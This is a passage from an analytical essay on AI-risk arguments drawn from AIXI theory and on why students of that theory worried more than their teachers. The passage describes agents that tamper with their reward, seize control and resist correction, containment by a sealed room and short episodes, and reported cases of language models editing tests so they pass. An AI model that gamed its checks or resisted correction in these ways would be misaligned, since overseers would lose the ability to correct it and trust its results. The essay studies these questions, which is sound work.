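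The fifth assumption is that if nobody can rule something out, it is probably possible. This inference often fails. Nobody has proved that large numbers can't be factorised quickly on an ordinary computer, yet most cryptographers doubt that they can. Cohen argues that an agent in the real world has an enormous number of possible plans and needs only one to work, so the burden of proof is on those who say that none would. It seems unwise to assume that no plan would work for an agent connected to the internet, but this is a judgment about the world and has not been proved.

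Few people would dispute the sixth assumption, because it is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". Cohen doesn't apply it to machines only as capable as a human, or even as Einstein. The argument therefore can't be used to predict when dangerous machines might arrive, and it doesn't apply to systems that people could still overpower.

### An agent in a locked room

Cohen and Hutter had already designed an agent to avoid this problem in a 2020 paper with Badri Vellambi. They start from AIXI, which they expect to eventually hijack its reward, and change what it can gain by doing so. The agent works in short episodes and cares only about its reward in the current one. During an episode, a human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, gives it tasks and enters its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. Nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward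 before the episode ends, and the agent doesn't care about later rewards.

The earlier numbers show why the design needs both the short episodes and the room. In an episode of 20 steps, the camera test still has an expected loss of 0.7, but its expected benefit falls to 0.1 × 0.2 × 19 = 0.38, so the agent doesn't run it. If the agent instead thinks the near hypothesis is as likely as not, the expected loss is only 0.3 and the expected benefit is 1.9, so it runs the test. Short episodes reduce the agent's incentive to run the test but don't always remove it.

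An agent confined to the room can answer questions and draft plans, but it can't run a factory or pursue a research project over several months, which would be the most valuable uses of a superintelligent agent. A company that left out the room would have a more useful product. The room also doesn't stop the agent from flattering or frightening the operator inside it to get a better mark. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, and its guarantee holds only in the long run. In a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that he suspects the agent is unambitious for its whole lifetime, but that he put "asymptotically" in the title because this is what he has shown.

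Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose another kind of remedy in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent would judge every possible future by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing from changing the function. This extends the idea behind the 2016 result. Cohen objects that the agent could still falsify the observations fed into the function, and that the proposed fix for this requires a correct model of the world that designers can't supply.

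A cruder safeguard relates to Hutter's question about suicide. The 2018 survey by Everitt and colleagues describes a proof that AIXI would prefer its world to end if all its rewards lay between −1 and 0, because the theory counts death as a reward of 0. An agent that expects −0.2 per step for 1,000 steps would prefer death to a total of −200. Designers could use this as a tripwire, because any system clever enough to find a way to destroy itself would do so. The tripwire could fail if the agent were able to secure the maximum reward of 0 permanently, since seizing control would then be as good for it as death.

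### From ideal agents to language models

Given the disputed assumptions, the theory does predict danger from an agent that maximises the reward it observes, keeps learning from that reward, plans far ahead and can outplay the people around it. A language model differs from such an agent. It first learns to predict human-written text, without any reward from its surroundings. Reward comes in later training, and developers usually stop updating the model's weights before they release it.

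A model that receives no reward while it works can't run the camera test. Cohen considers such agents potentially promising, but they are not obviously safe. An agent that can never decide between the near and distant hypotheses has reason to serve both, so it might improve the world and also put enormous resources into guarding a piece of paper. Many developers also penalise a model during reward training for drifting too far from its original imitation of human text. This resembles quantilisation, because it keeps the model to actions a person might plausibly take. Cohen expects developers to weaken the penalty as reward training improves, since a less restricted model can score higher.

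Reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers didn't intend, has become familiar in language models. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported models that were supposed to make a program pass its tests but instead changed the tests or wrote code that worked only for those tests. The 2017 paper leads us to expect this, because training rewards passing the tests (the observed reward) rather than producing a working program (the true reward).

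Test tampering is weaker support for the 2022 argument, because a model may do it merely because similar tricks earned reward in training, much as the boat circled its lagoon without any concept of a reward channel. Stronger support would come from a model that looked for the source of its score in an unfamiliar setting, gave up points for a while to learn how the scoring worked, and then tried to stop people from correcting it. These are the steps in the camera example, and evaluators can look for each separately.

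Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign and that developers could typically fix it by modifying the objective. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI will instead tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective and judges its actions only by their consequences, because human preferences are too complex for anyone to write down in full.

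Much of the argument depends on the objective being fixed. Developers now revise a model's objective from one version to the next, as the designers of the boat race could change how their game awarded points. This works as long as people notice the fault and the system can't stop them from correcting it. The 2016 result on self-modification gives a reason to doubt that this would keep working, since a more capable agent may act to keep its old goal.

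## Why did the students worry more than their teachers?

The results on reward tampering can't explain the difference by themselves, because Hutter helped to write several of them and Schmidhuber had always accepted that a machine can have any goal. Some other possible explanations can be tested against the order of events. The students would have been worried before they studied universal AI theory if worry led them to choose it, but only afterwards if the theory caused the worry. If they began to worry because they worked for companies building powerful systems, they should have shown no sign of it before joining one.

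### Did worried people choose the theory?

Leike has given the clearest account of how his concern began. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said that he became interested in general AI and its safety around 2012, when he was doing a master's degree, wondering what to do with his career and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". His work was on software verification, which tries to prove that a program does what it should. He came across AIXI only later. Nobody knew at the time how a general AI would work, so he wanted to study something that would hold whichever approach succeeded. AIXI also appealed to him because he could prove things about it.

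Leike, then, was interested in safety before he took up the theory, which he chose for its generality and its proofs. But he was recalling events from seven years earlier, and his interest in safety doesn't show that he was alarmed. In an earlier interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he complained that people who care about the far future tend to be "very alarmist". He also disliked the term "AI safety" because it wrongly suggests that all other AI research is unsafe.

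Legg's case is less clear. He told TIME in 2023 that he first estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university and begin his doctorate in 2003. He therefore expected human-level AI before he worked on AIXI. But a person can expect such machines without fearing them, as Schmidhuber does, and Legg's earliest dated warning is in his 2008 thesis, after five years of work on the theory.

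Shane Legg wanted to build AGI and worried about its safety before he had a company of his own. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated but came after his thesis, Despres asked what he would love to accomplish before he died. Legg answered, "Invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place." He also listed the safety of advanced AI among his current interests, alongside financial markets and neural networks.

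Judging by the titles of his theses, Everitt seems to have come to safety through the theory, though he may have worried about safety for years before writing about it. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, he wrote his bachelor's thesis on automated theorem proving in 2010 and his master's thesis on universal induction in 2013, both in Stockholm. He then worked on safety in Canberra, where he wrote "the first PhD thesis fully focused on AGI safety", according to a biographical note for a talk by Everitt (2022).

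| Student | First dated work on the theory | First dated sign of concern | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Doctorate, from 2003 | Thesis, 2008 | Unclear, though his forecast came before both |
| Leike | Discovery of AIXI, 2012 | Online reading, around 2012 | Concern |
| Everitt | Master's thesis, 2013 | Paper on self-modification, 2016 | Probably the theory |
| Cohen | Paper with Hutter, 2020 | The same paper | Unknown |

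The idea that worried people chose the theory fits Leike well, may fit Legg, and probably doesn't fit Everitt. It is more plausible than these few cases suggest, because anyone who took general AI seriously in those years had few places to study it. Legg told TIME that a lot of people found talk of general AI "completely bonkers". Hutter's group offered a respectable mathematical way to work on the subject, which would have attracted people who hoped for general AI as well as people who feared it.

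The same applies to the teachers, who also came to the field for their own reasons. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel introduced Schmidhuber as a researcher "who wants to build an optimal scientist and then retire". For somebody with that ambition, a machine that surpasses its maker is a success. Leike read about safety before he learned the theory, so he was likely to see the same machine as a problem to solve first.

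### Did the theory make the danger visible?

AIXI does whatever earns the most reward, but its formula doesn't specify what earns reward. A student of the theory can hardly avoid asking what happens if the designers reward the wrong things. If this question caused the students' worry, their reasons should come from the theory, and people who know it equally well should be about equally worried.

Cohen's reasons do come from the theory. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Michael Cohen*, the only reason he gives for caring about the subject is the reward-tampering argument from his 2022 paper with Hutter and Osborne.

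Leike turned the gap in Hutter's formula into a research programme, but he doesn't say that the formula made him worry. At DeepMind his team trained agents on a reward that a neural network had learned from human judgments, and the agents exploited flaws in that reward. In the Atari game Hero, a player scores by shooting spiders with a laser. One agent learned to walk up to a spider, start firing and turn away so that it missed. The network rewarded this as if the shot were about to hit, so the agent kept repeating it. Leike said people could prevent this by continuing to give feedback while the agent was learning.

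This is the difference between observed and true reward that Everitt and his co-authors had studied mathematically. Yet Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his mistake as a student was getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing papers but don't carry over to real systems. He still found AIXI useful for thinking about where the field was heading. In his case, the theory gave direction to a concern he already had.

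Legg's worry can't have come from reward tampering either. In his thesis he warned that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, which could serve good or bad intentions. Ring and Orseau published their paper on the delusion box three years later.

He may instead have learned a simpler lesson from the theory, that intelligence and goals are separate. In their 2018 survey, Everitt and colleagues argue that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence captures what matters for control, because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, a much more intelligent one will typically get its way. They add that a system won't automatically acquire good goals as it becomes more intelligent. For example, an agent built to calculate digits of π has no reason to conclude that human happiness would be a worthier aim.

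Knowing the theory is clearly not enough to make somebody worry, because the teachers knew it too. Hutter signed the survey, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts any utility function. Schmidhuber also sat on the committee for Legg's defence, and according to the USI notice, the thesis ends with the possibility and significance of highly intelligent machines. Joel Veness and Tor Lattimore worked on the same mathematics with Hutter, and neither is known for public warnings.

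Working out a theory's consequences may have more effect on a researcher's views. Between 2016 and 2022 Hutter co-wrote papers on self-modification, corrupted rewards and agents that take control of their reward. During that time he went from declining to judge the singularity to describing the control problem as a possible existential risk. Schmidhuber co-wrote none of these papers, and his views changed much less. We would expect this if the results themselves were persuasive. But Hutter also spent those years working with students who cared about safety, and they may have persuaded him in conversation.

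### Who else influenced them?

The most obvious outside influence is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the institute's mission was to build safe advanced AI, and it cited the enormous good such a system could do. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* says the mission moved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, and names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of early work on AI safety.

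Researchers in this movement usually pictured an advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. AIXI is such an agent, so people could easily carry ideas from one group to the other. Leike did so when he worked with MIRI during his doctorate. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Leike and his MIRI co-authors defined similar agents that can include one another in the environments they consider and, in the long run, learn to predict one another's actions. After his doctorate, Leike spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed.

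All of this happened after 2012, and Leike was already interested in safety by then. He may have read Yudkowsky's writing or the discussions on LessWrong online that year, but he doesn't name any text or website. We can only infer that outside writers influenced him before Hutter did.

Legg knew the Singularity Institute by 2008, since he praised it in his thesis and then won a prize from its Canadian branch. But he disagreed with its strategy. Before he founded DeepMind, he wrote in a blog post that the institute seemed to consider general AI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming for a provably correct design, could be safe. He thought betting on a single approach meant almost certain failure. He would have preferred an organisation that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would develop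 general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making a design safe once one team had made serious progress.

This plan is close to the position Legg later took with Kruel, that people can't make a machine safe before they understand what kind of machine it will be. He shared the institute's concern but didn't accept its solution. Timelines Wiki describes early safety work as closely tied to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, but Legg didn't seem to belong to that movement. When Despres asked which values he preferred among those of the extropians, an early transhumanist group, Legg replied that he didn't know much about them.

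Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, appeared in 2014, too late to have started Legg's or Leike's concern, though it might have influenced Everitt, Cohen and Hutter. Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, cite it for each of the first three statements about danger in their 2018 survey, one of which is that general AI could be catastrophic if nobody knows how to control it. In 2012 Hutter had discussed humans losing control without calling it a catastrophe. The citations don't show whether the book changed his mind or his co-authors supplied the references.

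Money explains less, because for Legg and Hutter it came after the work. Legg won his prize after finishing the thesis, and Hutter co-wrote safety papers in 2016 and 2017, before he received money from the Future of Life Institute's 2018 programme. Researchers sometimes choose a subject in the hope of future funding, but safety was not the obvious choice for somebody who wanted money. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that technical safety lacked people far more than funds, and that anyone with a doctorate in machine learning could easily find a comfortable, well-paid job elsewhere.

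Schmidhuber had some contact with these ideas too. He answered Kruel's questions in 2011 and replied to Chalmers in 2012, and both times argued that nobody could guarantee friendly AI. So outside influence can't be the whole explanation, although a few questions by email are much less exposure than Leike got from collaborating with MIRI and spending months in Oxford.

### Did working at AI companies change their minds?

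Legg and Leike were both concerned before they worked at DeepMind. Leike's interest in safety began several years before DeepMind hired him, and Wood heard Legg present his Halloween Scenario to about 50 people in October 2009, the year before Legg co-founded the company. But an earlier job may have contributed to Legg's concern, because around 2000 he had worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind, a company trying to build a general thinking machine.

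Leike's concern was a reason to join DeepMind. He had chosen theory because nobody knew how to build a general AI. Then DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games, and its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. Leike concluded that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward, was promising. It had little theory behind it, and some of that theory implied it shouldn't work, so he turned to experiments. He told the Future of Life Institute that people who work on alignment should be part of the project that builds general AI, because developers can't add safety later.

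Legg also influenced who joined DeepMind. He told TIME that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon general AI might arrive and what risks it might pose, to see how they reacted. The company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. All three founders, including Legg, interviewed Leike. People who took these risks seriously thus had an advantage with at least one interviewer, which may partly explain why so many of the concerned students joined DeepMind. In 2019 Legg also recruited Hutter, his former teacher.

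In the years after they joined DeepMind, Legg and Leike became more hopeful. In the Despres interview Legg said that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety, but that the problem was very tricky and he was "not expecting much". By 2023 he was giving a 70 per cent chance that he and others would have solved the problem by 2028. He still put the chance of human-level AI by then at 50 per cent. If the two events are independent, the chance of having the machine without the solution at that date is

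$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.15$$

The true figure could be anywhere between 0 and 30 per cent, depending on how the events are connected. It would be close to 0 if nobody could build such a machine without solving the problem first. It would reach 30 per cent if the fast progress that produced the machine left no time to make it safe. This is not a probability of extinction, since a machine without a proven solution might still behave well.

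While leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic because recent developments had been favourable and large language models were very helpful. He may be right, since a program trained on human writing has far more information about what people want than one trained only on Atari games. But people who work for a company that builds such systems also have motives to believe the systems can be made safe, and hopeful people are more likely to take such jobs in the first place.

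Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, was more alarmed. According to Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament*, he told a parliamentary committee that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. The contrast with Leike fits the idea that working at a company makes people more hopeful, but the two may have differed because they had different kinds of AI in mind. Cohen warned about agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward, while Leike was encouraged by language models.

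### Do they disagree about whether anyone can steer the outcome?

The teachers expected competition to determine machines' goals, whatever the designers intend. Their students Legg and Leike are more optimistic in this respect, because they treat those goals as an engineering problem that people can solve. People have more reason to warn others of a disaster if they think a few hundred more researchers might prevent it than if they think nobody can change the outcome. The students may therefore seem more afraid partly because they are more confident that warnings will help.

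Leike bases his confidence on the claim that judging behaviour is easier than producing it. He can tell from a video whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, although he can't do one himself. If this also holds for difficult tasks, people can supervise machines more capable than themselves. The claim may fail when consequences take years to appear or when only an expert could spot the mistake. For such tasks, he proposed that other AI systems help people judge.

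In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", so its values had to be right from the start. Language models at the time produced answers without first weighing alternatives. He wanted a system that would list its options, predict the consequences of each and judge them ethically before it acted, as a careful person does with a hard decision.

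Patel objected that people mainly fear that a machine will care about the wrong effects of its actions, not that it will fail to foresee them. Legg agreed that designers would also have to give the machine a good understanding of ethics and communicate which values it should follow. The objection is serious for someone with Legg's training, because AIXI predicts consequences as well as any agent could but would use an understanding of ethics only to get more reward. Step-by-step reasoning helps if the system's goal is already to do what is right. It also lets people inspect the system's reasoning, provided that the reasoning they can read determines what the system does.

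Legg was already worried when he expected little from safety research, so his later confidence in it can't be why he began to worry. The students also don't all see the problem as purely one of engineering. Cohen wants governments to act, and Legg feared in 2011 that companies and governments might start an arms race. Belief in a technical solution better explains why Legg and Leike chose the work they did than why they were concerned.

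The teachers' belief in competition doesn't explain Schmidhuber's cheerfulness either. If he thought machines would kill everyone and nobody could stop them, he would presumably be gloomier than any of the students. To remain cheerful, he must also believe that machines will leave humans in peace, or that the machines' future is good even if they don't.

### Facts and values

Schmidhuber's view rests on both factual predictions and values. To separate the two, suppose everybody agreed on the facts: machines will take over the important work, no human will be harmed, and the machines will have rich conscious lives. Schmidhuber would welcome this future because he thinks the universe should become more complex. Somebody who thinks that people should decide their own future would still object, since humans would no longer be in charge. Hutter declined in 2012 to say which future he would want.

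Schmidhuber has not said that he would welcome human extinction if machines stripped the Earth for materials. He argues at length that AIs will be more interested in space and will want to protect life, and he would hardly need these arguments if human deaths didn't matter to him. His disagreement with Cohen about extinction is therefore largely about facts. Cohen expects an advanced agent to need the Earth's resources to secure its reward, while Schmidhuber expects most machines to find what they need elsewhere.

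The students' values are harder to establish because the students seldom defend them. Cohen names the extinction of biological life as his reason for concern and takes for granted that it would be bad. Everitt and colleagues compare safety research to building earthquake-proof houses in a city where an earthquake is unlikely. The comparison convinces anyone who already regards the outcome as a catastrophe, but it is not an argument against welcoming the machines. When Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris why AI mattered, he mentioned what it could do about poverty and animal suffering. It is reasonable to infer that all of them put human survival ahead of cosmic complexity, but they have rarely had to choose between the two in public.

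Legg hopes for more than humans staying in control. He told TIME that an "extremely capable and ethical intelligence system" could make the world much better, and that people with merely human intelligence can't easily know what such a world would be like. Schmidhuber could agree with most of this. But Legg thinks the future will be good only if designers make sure that a superintelligent machine shares human ethics, while Schmidhuber expects the survivors to define good values afterwards.

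People's values can also influence what they believe about the facts. Somebody who finds a galaxy full of machines wonderful has less reason to search for ways it could go wrong, and somebody who fears extinction may overlook reasons why it might not happen. Schmidhuber has admitted that his wish to witness the Omega point may have affected his choice of historical events. A similar wish might make him too ready to believe that machines will leave the Earth alone. This is speculation, and it doesn't show that he is wrong.

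### How large is the gap?

The contrast between teachers and students seems smaller in light of Hutter's record. He has signed papers that call uncontrolled general AI potentially catastrophic and describe how agents might disempower people. Everitt and colleagues list the Australian National University among the prominent institutions for AGI safety research, although all three worked there.

But co-authoring a safety paper doesn't show how worried someone is. The 2018 survey gives two reasons to study the safety of machines that don't exist yet. One is precaution, and the other is scientific, because how humans could control machines more intelligent than themselves is a philosophically stimulating question. A mathematician could have written all of Hutter's joint papers for the second reason alone. His own grant summary is better evidence of concern.

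Legg worries more than Schmidhuber, but on whether people should try to build machines that could surpass them, he is closer to Schmidhuber than to anyone who wants a ban. Legg has spent most of his career trying to build the kind of machine he warned about, and Schmidhuber has wanted for decades to build one that could surpass him. At DeepMind, Legg started a community for staff interested in general AI, which had about 600 members in 2023, around a quarter of the company.

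Many of the other students never made safety their subject. Four of the ten people in the earlier comparison did, if we include Cohen, who was only a co-author. Today we could say the same of one of the two teachers, since Hutter now works on the control problem. By that crude count the teachers are no less concerned than the students. The count for 2012 would have been none of the two, but that is also weak evidence of a difference between generations. If every person had a 40 per cent chance of taking up safety, independently of the others, the chance that neither of two teachers would do so is

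$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

We would therefore see two unconcerned teachers by chance more than a third of the time. The people also influenced one another, so they provide even less evidence than ten independent cases would.

Schmidhuber is the only teacher who still differs sharply from the worried students, and he advised only one of them, Legg. The pattern may therefore be one man's unusual opinion, which his values and his belief that machines will go into space explain better than anything about teachers and students in general.

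There are about as many explanations as people, so it is easy to find one that fits each person in hindsight. Leike's interest in safety led him to the theory, Everitt's interest in the theory probably led him to safety, and an early forecast and a strong imagination may have been almost enough to worry Legg. The most useful new evidence would come from former students who have said nothing in public. If many of them had no interest in safety before learning the theory and became worried afterwards, the theory would be a more likely cause. If they stayed calm, it would be more likely that the well-known students were already worried or became worried for reasons outside their studies.
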